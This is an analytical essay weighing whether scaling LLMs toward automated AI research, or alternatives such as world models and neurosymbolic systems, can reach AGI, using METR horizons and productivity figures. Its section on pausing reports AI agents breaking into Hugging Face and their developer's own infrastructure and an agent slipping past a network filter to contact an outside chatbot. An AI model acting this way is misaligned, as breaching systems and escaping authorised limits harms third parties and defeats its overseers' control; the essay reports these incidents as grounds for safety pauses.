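OpenAI wants to keep improving LLMs until they can do AI research, and its chief executive hopes that they will help find what today's models lack. The idea is roughly that an AI that can't learn an unfamiliar job over several months might still help invent one that can. This version of the scaling route comes closest to a stated plan, because OpenAI has set two dates and published measurements of its progress.

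### What Altman said in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood it. He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and said OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. TIME reported that Gary Marcus disagreed, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft thought it was too uncertain for anyone to make categorical declarations.

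Fourteen months later, Altman sounded less sure that OpenAI already had everything it needed. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes his answer to a question about undervalued areas of research. Altman told a room of students that he bet there was "another new architecture to find", and he expected it to improve on transformers by as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, an older type of neural network. He thought models had finally become smart enough to help find it.

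Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, called this a significant retreat from the claim of January 2025. His headline goes further than the quotation, since Altman didn't say that AGI requires the new architecture. A company can know one way to build something and still hope for a better one. But Marcus is right that Altman's emphasis had changed. In 2025 Altman spoke as if the remaining work was mostly engineering, and in 2026 he recommended searching for a discovery as important as the transformer. The plan moved from scaling models with additions to scaling them until they can automate research. It still depends on scaling, because the scaled-up models are supposed to help with the search.

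### How OpenAI measured its research intern

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that this goal became the company's "North Star". Pachocki imagined the 2028 system as a research laboratory inside a data centre, with many agents that could keep working indefinitely.

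On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the first goal, an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that the announcement came a day after OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misaligned behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference later that month.

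The definition is quite easy to meet, because it doesn't specify a success rate, a cost or a limit on human help. A system that finished one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it every hour, would arguably qualify.

According to figures OpenAI published, by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly points out that this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The total also includes time agents spend on bad experiments, even if they run all night.

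The median member of the research staff was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Staff were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had more chips. Fewer people were asking for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

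The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but somebody had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The intervention rate for tasks of several days would be a better test of the claim to have built an intern. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the results may be weak evidence about open-ended research.

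Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This may understate the agents' role in planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the code for running it. But OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Anthropic's index and the work that remains

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate work by other copies of Claude, the 26% estimate is too high, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

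Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off. On a simple reading, Anthropic was halfway to that threshold. But the first quarter of the work may have been the easiest to automate, and AI leading a task under supervision isn't the same as AI automating it.

Anthropic has run into this problem with code. Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code by mid-2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long,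 so research goes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

Anthropic has considered whether progress will stall but thinks it unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far, according to The Decoder. That is a weak reason, because a steady trend can still flatten, as processor speeds did in the 2000s after rising quickly in the 1990s.

### Extending METR's time horizons

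METR, an organization outside the AI companies, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people took.

By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 about 3.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" that spring. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

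A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

and at four months each, that is between 13 and 14 months. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, so a model might complete half of all month-long tasks by about May 2027. A six-month project, or 1,000 working hours, would take six doublings, which ends in March 2028. That happens to be OpenAI's date for its automated researcher, though OpenAI hasn't said that it chose the date this way.

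This extrapolation is fragile because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The calculation starts at that limit and extends it tenfold. If the model's true horizon was 32 hours, the projected date for reaching a one-month horizon would be four months earlier. METR also corrected its method in March, which cut some recent values by up to 20%, and in June it described its newest figures as not robust.

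The doubling time matters more than the starting point. The length of tasks that a model can complete half the time would reach a month in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, or in January 2028 if it doubles every 196 days, the average since 2019. But a company can't leave a researcher that fails half the time alone for a month. If the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are a quarter as long as those it completes 50% of the time, reaching a month at 80% would take two more doublings, or another eight months.

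Even a perfect measurement would cover only the kinds of task in METR's collection. Those tasks must be ones that somebody can score, but a large part of research is deciding what would count as an answer.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this part of research directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each question to an agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the agents' work. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on.

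Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, chips for experiments and web access. They read the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The only human help with the engineering was fixing one bug in the harness. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

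The agents went wrong mainly when an idea failed. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours using small or artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method worked. Its grader called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither started over, though both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

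Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness. The model found better data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and published the reviews so that others can judge. They also asked 12 of their co-authors for predictions beforehand. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would be at least weakly acceptable was 30%, but nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. So the agents' engineering was better than the team expected, even though their research was poor.

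Few human interns could write a NeurIPS paper in six days, so the study doesn't refute OpenAI's claim to have built an intern. It is a more serious problem for the 2028 goal, because a researcher has to notice when a project is failing. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out after their study.

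Companies may also be able to train the missing judgement by rewarding agents for satisfying AI reviewers. The AI reviewers of the two papers found many of the faults that the human graders later criticised. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Can LLMs invent what they lack?

The main objection to reaching AGI this way is that if LLMs lack something AGI needs, they may also lack the ability to invent it. For example, an agent that can't learn from three weeks of failed experiments would be poorly equipped to discover how machines could learn from experience.

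*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem. Research agents might become excellent at improving whatever a benchmark measures, yet remain poor at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. Each generation would then be better at the same narrow work, such as speeding up code or doing mathematics, but would still learn inefficiently in new environments.

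One reply is that inventors don't need the abilities they give to machines. People who couldn't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads built calculators that can multiply them. This defeats the general objection, but research itself may require some abilities, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested seemed to lack a few of them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow work could also produce a broad discovery by accident. An agent trying to raise a benchmark score might find an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps updating a model's weights while people use the model. This could happen, but it depends on one particular discovery, and nobody can predict when that would occur.

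The most convincing reply is that people can supply the judgement. A human researcher could choose the direction and recognise dead ends while thousands of agents ran the experiments. Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis was roughly this kind of partnership. OpenAI's stated goal for 2028 also keeps human supervision. Involving people makes the plan more plausible but also slower, because the agents can't get far ahead of the people directing them.

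Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If that result holds up, the objection will depend on whether good individual decisions produce good projects. The agents that shadowed those two NeurIPS papers made many sensible local changes but still wrote bad papers.

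Progress may depend heavily on how quickly researchers can test the missing ability. An agent can check within minutes whether a piece of code runs faster, and try again hundreds of times a day. Checking whether a model remembers a skill after a month takes a month, unless researchers find a shorter test that predicts the result. Without such a test, a laboratory could run a thousand versions at once but still complete only 12 rounds of experiments a year.

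### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Supporters of automated research often expect it to speed itself up, because better AI would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without additional researchers or chips.

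The 15% figure is based on recent progress. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled. To keep up that pace without more people or chips, AI would have to triple the effective amount of research by itself. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 7 points, so each point would have to increase effective research by about 15% (1.15^7 ≈ 2.7). If each point adds less than that, progress slows down unless people keep adding researchers or chips, and if each adds more, progress speeds up.

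To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

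Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. On these figures, AI research is still well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first 11 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last five. The recent gain would then be about 22% per point, above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They also note OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

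Their model could also overestimate how fast progress would be. Some new algorithms work well only in very large training runs, so automated researchers might find improvements that nobody has enough chips to use. Progress on the parts of training that AI can improve may also speed things up only briefly before the slower parts become the bottleneck, as happened with faster coding at Anthropic.

A loop below the threshold can still be very useful. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. In that model, improvements shared between companies can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is.

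OpenAI's plan could work without an accelerating loop. If agents only doubled the speed of research, and people used the time saved to find a way for models to keep learning, the plan would have worked. A loop that accelerated only in coding and mathematics would be much more dramatic but might still not reach AGI.

### When OpenAI would stop

OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely let AI fully take over its own improvement. It promises to slow or stop when it can't adequately safeguard a system, and in 2026 it did so several times.

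During a test of their hacking abilities in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the software service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

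On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed chips to other models. OpenAI concludes that debates about pacing AI should consider where the freed computing goes. A pause on one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

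A larger pause followed in September. After an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. It promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

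OpenAI went on developing new models after the September pause. The graph of base-model losses that Pachocki published in November extends to GPT-6.2, but it doesn't show when OpenAI trained that model or what safeguards it had added. By then, Pachocki was calling for companies to agree on shared limits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had asked in June for a verifiable global way to slow or pause AI development. A shared system would be more reliable than separate promises, because when one company stops alone, its rivals continue.

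### OpenAI's answers to the six questions

These pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes stop because a model is dangerous, but not what would persuade it that the method isn't working.

| Question | OpenAI's answer so far |
|---|---|
| What is the target? | A loose definition of the intern, and no stated test for the 2028 researcher |
| What will the developers do? | Build better research agents and give them longer tasks under human supervision |
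| Why should that reach AGI? | Agents already speed up parts of research, but there is little evidence that they can find a missing breakthrough |
| What resources will it take? | No published estimate of the compute that the 2028 researcher needs |
| What checkpoints would show progress? | September 2026 and March 2028, with OpenAI judging both |
| What result would show failure? | Conditions for a safety pause, but none for changing the method |

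OpenAI's dated checkpoints improve on Gwern's essay, which had none, and on Aschenbrenner's, which set clear ones mainly for chips and power. OpenAI could improve them further by letting outsiders grade the second checkpoint. For instance, it could give its system the questions from 20 unpublished papers, ask the original authors to review the results, and say in advance that it will have missed its goal unless they judge at least ten good enough to accept, regardless of how many hours its agents worked.

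## The alternatives to scaling, judged as plans

Many of the people who call LLMs a dead end have their own idea of how to build AGI, and several now run well-funded companies to pursue it. François Chollet's search over programs is one example. We should judge these alternatives by the same six questions we apply to scaling. Otherwise we would be comparing scaling, whose faults are known, with idealized versions of the alternatives.

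### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. He says LLMs don't understand the physical world, have no persistent memory and can't plan by predicting the consequences of actions. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he accepts that LLMs are becoming really good at code but says this won't lead to human-level intelligence "at all".

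A world model predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the agent acted differently. A developer could train one to generate the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, as an LLM generates the next token. But nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) argues that generative methods work badly on such data. In 2022 LeCun proposed an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). When the model includes actions, training has three steps:

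1. An encoder turns the current scene into a list of numbers, s, that summarises it.
2. A predictor, P, takes s and a proposed action, a, and estimates the summary of the next scene.
3. The encoder summarises what actually happened, s′, and training shrinks the gap between the estimate and s′.

In its simplest form,

loss = |P(s, a) − s′|²

Because training compares summaries instead of pixels, the encoder can omit the leaves and still record the ball rolling towards the road. But it could also give every scene the same summary, which would reduce the loss to zero and make the model useless, so developers have to add something to the training that prevents this.

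To plan, the software tries many actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and the predicted results of three possible movements are at distances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 from the goal. The robot starts the third movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It trained the model on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots in unfamiliar laboratories used the model to pick up and move objects they hadn't seen before, and Meta reported success rates of 65–80%. LeCun and some future AMI Labs staff then published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model of images and text. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at visual understanding, a modest result, but needed 2.85 times fewer decoding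 operations.

Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the JEPA training target but showed that current models are still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes later work, co-authored by LeCun, on a model that adapts during planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

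These results are promising for robots, but LeCun's supporters also hope that world models will predict cause and effect in areas such as product launches. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that simulating actions before taking them still works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

LeCun has also underestimated LLMs before. In a 2022 interview he said that no text-trained model would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes such things down. LLMs were soon answering questions about this correctly. He may still be right about acting in the physical world, but this mistake is a good reason to be wary of his other claims about what text can't teach.

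AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it "starts with fundamental research" and can't release a product in three months as a typical applied AI start-up can (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). LeCun has given no date for a first world model, and Wikiwand's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* puts a saleable product around five years away. In September, a vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

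### Learning from experience alone

Other researchers think human text limits LLMs because it mainly teaches them what people already know. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. In this view, LLMs lack a way to keep learning from the consequences of their actions, and so to go beyond what people know. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

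Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out one of the main methods, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. Neuroscientists later found much the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system. Leaving out the usual discount for delayed rewards, the rule is

V ← V + α(r + V′ − V)

V is the agent's estimate of how well things will turn out from here, V′ is its estimate one step later, r is any reward it receives in between, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a chess game, then a 70% chance one move later. With α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the final positions to the opening.

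The best result is still AlphaZero. In 2017 it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without human games, and beat the strongest programs in each. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten a day about 12,000 years.

Unlike chess, running a hospital has no perfect simulator, and no hospital could allow 44 million attempts. A learner that starts from nothing also lacks the early successes that pretraining gives an LLM, so advocates of pure reinforcement learning need to explain how it would first succeed at an open-ended job. Sutton and Silver's essay sets no dated milestones for this.

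### Neurosymbolic systems

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks lack reliable abstract reasoning and need explicit symbols and rules. A program with the rule "if x is y's parent, x is older than y" can apply it to any two people, even if it has never encountered their names. A network that learned the pattern from examples might apply it less reliably to unusual cases. In 2020 Marcus proposed combining neural networks with a large store of knowledge, tools for reasoning over it, and models that keep track of people, places and events. He listed these components but gave no timetable or estimate of the compute needed.

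Belova, Kansal and colleagues make a more detailed proposal of the same kind in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). They think LLMs reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already built rigorous abstractions. They want to build similar abstractions for other fields, including knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. If a graph records that drug A blocks an enzyme that breaks down drug B, software can generate a question about taking both drugs and work out the answer, which is that the level of drug B may rise. Developers would train small specialist models on such questions, and a general model would send each part of a user's request to the right specialist.

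Belova and colleagues' proposal changes the goal as well as the method. They think a single AGI would be redundant if a society of specialists could outperform large general models in every field.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is a good example of a hybrid. It solved Olympiad geometry problems by using a neural network to suggest additions to a diagram and a symbolic program to deduce what follows. The old difficulty with the symbolic part is getting knowledge into symbols. In the 1970s researchers turned doctors' expertise into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing infections, but had to leave out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Anyone writing rules for managing a difficult employee would face the same problem.

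Marcus can fairly claim the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a neurosymbolic success, since it combined Claude with Lean. But Lean was added to a very large LLM and didn't replace it. Neurosymbolic AI is therefore an alternative to scaling alone, but barely one to scaling LLMs and adding tools like Lean.

Marcus has set clearer tests for scaling than for his own neurosymbolic approach. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that by 2029 AI would still fail most of five tasks, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. AI now seems much closer to converting proofs than to cooking. Even if LLMs failed all five tasks, that wouldn't show that a neurosymbolic system would pass them.

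### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. He said the second would probably have the better career, and that LLMs are like the first. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He had ideas about the missing principle but wouldn't describe them, because AI companies no longer discuss such ideas freely.

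That gives outsiders a target and a wide range of dates, but no method to assess. By the standard used for scaling, it's a research programme and not yet a plan.

The other programmes are further along, but each has a large step without evidence:

| Programme | Best public evidence | Step still without evidence | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | Robots moving unfamiliar objects | Planning abstract work | Product in about five years |
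| Experience alone | Superhuman board games | First successes in open-ended jobs | None |
| Neurosymbolic | Olympiad geometry, checked proofs | Rules for knowledge nobody has written down | None |
| Sutskever | No public method | The method itself | 5 to 20 years |

Nobody leading these programmes has named a result that would make them give up. The programmes do worse on the six questions than OpenAI, which at least set two dates and reported on the first.

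The comparison is a little unfair because the alternatives have had far less money than scaling. AMI Labs' $1.03 billion would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute at its late-2026 rate. At that price, funding a few such programmes may be an excellent bet even if most fail. But critics can't use them to show that a better plan than scaling already exists.

### How much data a child needs

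All four programmes promise a better way of learning. One common argument that it is needed is that people learn language from far fewer words than models do. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a generous allowance for the first 12 or 13 years. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times the BabyLM allowance.

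LeCun points out that children also see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

At four bytes per token, Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10^13 bytes, about half the visual data that Yann LeCun estimates a child takes in by age four. LeCun takes this as evidence that AI should learn from video. But most of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so vision can't explain most of the gap between children and language models.

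Defenders of LLMs reply that pretraining has to supply what humans get from evolution as well as from childhood. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain anything like a library of knowledge. Evolution could instead have supplied a better learning algorithm, and LeCun and Sutskever are looking for one. The word count also exaggerates the gap between children and LLMs, because an LLM learns dozens of languages and much law, medicine and programming that no child knows.

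Driving shows a similar gap. The Transformer article says its author qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours. That is perhaps 1,500 miles, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million. The cars drove many of those miles when they were already good enough to carry passengers, and a teenager starts with 16 years of experience of seeing and moving. Even allowing for both, nobody has come close to training a car to drive in 50 hours.

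### Continual learning

The other shortcoming critics name most often is in continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* divides the problem into three parts. Training on a new task can erase the ability to do an old one (catastrophic forgetting). Earlier training can make a network worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). And even a network that avoids both may fail to build on what it knows, whereas a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster.

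Scale has helped with the first of these. Larger pretrained networks forget less, partly because updates for different tasks interfere with each other less. Developers already train LLMs in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. According to Infinite Faculty, LLMs are weakest at building on what they have learned.

Experiments show how hard it is to fix one part without damaging another. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model retained only 19.3% of its first task after five more weight updates. Mixing old material into each update raised this to 84.8%. But the amount the model learned from each new task fell by about half over the series of updates, from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run, and its score on a test of common sense dropped by 13.7 points.

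The difficulty of updating a model also depends on the kind of update. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models twenty facts in sequence and found that varied examples did much more than repetition to help them use a fact. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued pretraining on text from after a model's cutoff date and reached more optimistic conclusions than earlier work, which had mostly used unrelated streams of data. Companies may therefore find it fairly easy to keep a model up to date with the world but much harder to make it learn one customer's business.

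### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that an LLM can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. Suppose developers train a transformer to imitate another network as that network learns the video game Breakout over a million training steps, then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may copy how a beginner or an expert plays. But to keep improving as the other network did, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will produce is to run it.

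He applies the same reasoning to people. An LLM may be good at imitating Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate how Joe learns during that month well enough to continue the process through years of building a new field.

Byrnes's best illustration is an experiment that he says nobody has tried, which is to train an LLM on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it to go beyond them. He predicts that the LLM would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can take only a limited number of such steps before it has to output text.

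Commenters replied that writing things down removes the limit. A model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and use it to understand the next idea. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes suited to how it reads. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook for the model to read. A person who has studied for a month understands her notes because her brain has changed, but the model's weights haven't changed, so it reads its own explanation "with fresh eyes" every time.

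This claim seems too strong, because reasoning models already solve problems that they can't solve in one pass by writing intermediate results and building on them. Claude did this on a much larger scale in its work on the Riemann proof, though it knew the surrounding mathematics from training and the central idea was largely Levent Alpöge's. The linear algebra experiment would be a much better test.

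Another reply is that automating AI research may not require learning this deep, because LLMs already know statistics, programming and machine learning. In that case, OpenAI's plan could work even if Byrnes were right about frozen weights, unless the missing breakthrough needs concepts as new as linear algebra once was.

Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, and that it will change weights. If a company adds such a method to an LLM, he could be right about imitation and supporters of scaling with additions could still be right about AGI. He doesn't claim that LLMs can never lead to superintelligence.

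### Learning after deployment in 2026

The simplest addition to a language model is a memory made of notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large, with its weights frozen, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with stored instructions. With a memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, it reached 28.9%, higher than Sonnet's own 24.8% without one. So notes can matter more than the choice of model when a task depends on information the model lacks. Byrnes would say that using notes isn't the same as learning a new field.

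More elaborate memory doesn't always help. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improved with experience on realistic tasks. Leaving earlier experience in the prompt worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned.

Google researchers have tried to move experience from the prompt into the weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares today's LLMs to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. The researchers' model alternates between using information and "sleeping". During sleep, it activates unused parameters, so that new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old, and trains them to reproduce the contents of its short-term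 memory. It then generates practice examples that mix new knowledge with old.

When the model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier ones barely fell, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. Ordinary fine-tuning erased that earlier learning. This is the most direct attempt so far to solve the memory problem, but learning a few languages is far less than what a person learns over years in a profession.

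The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which a model edited its own weights without ordinary training and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated the way they are supposed to in continual learning.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) proposes a sensible standard for such claims. Researchers should test new knowledge after the model has done unrelated tasks, check that the update hasn't damaged other behaviour, and compare the result with a model that simply kept notes. Predicting text better after an update isn't enough. By that standard, the results from 2026 are good evidence that LLMs can retain some new information, but not that they can keep building expertise for months.

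### How long would a new paradigm take?

If none of these additions is enough and AGI needs a new paradigm, people often conclude that it must be far away. In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow. The transformer was nine years old, so he used a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate the wait for something equally important. If a is the number of years since the last paradigm, then

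chance of waiting more than t further years = a / (a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance that the new paradigm arrives within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years and the 25th percentile is a little over five.

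The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment between the last paradigm and the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the next paradigm is more than t years away, the a years since the last one make up less than a/(a + t) of the gap, and the probability of that is also a/(a + t).

This is a reasonable guess for somebody who knows nothing else, but it depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes long reasoning in 2024. If AGI needs only another advance of that size, a is 2 and the median wait is two years. The rule also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as large as the transformer, so it doesn't support his description of it as "a useful upper bound".

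It isn't obvious that we should count in years, either. Suppose research effort has doubled every year since 2017. The next year would then produce roughly as much research as the previous nine combined. If we applied the same rule to research effort instead of time, the median wait would be one year.

There are also reasons to expect a longer wait. Alexander says laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, which means much of the growth in research isn't going towards finding one. The next paradigm also may not be the right one. Long reasoning was a major advance, but it didn't give LLMs a lasting memory, and AGI might need two or three more discoveries of that size.

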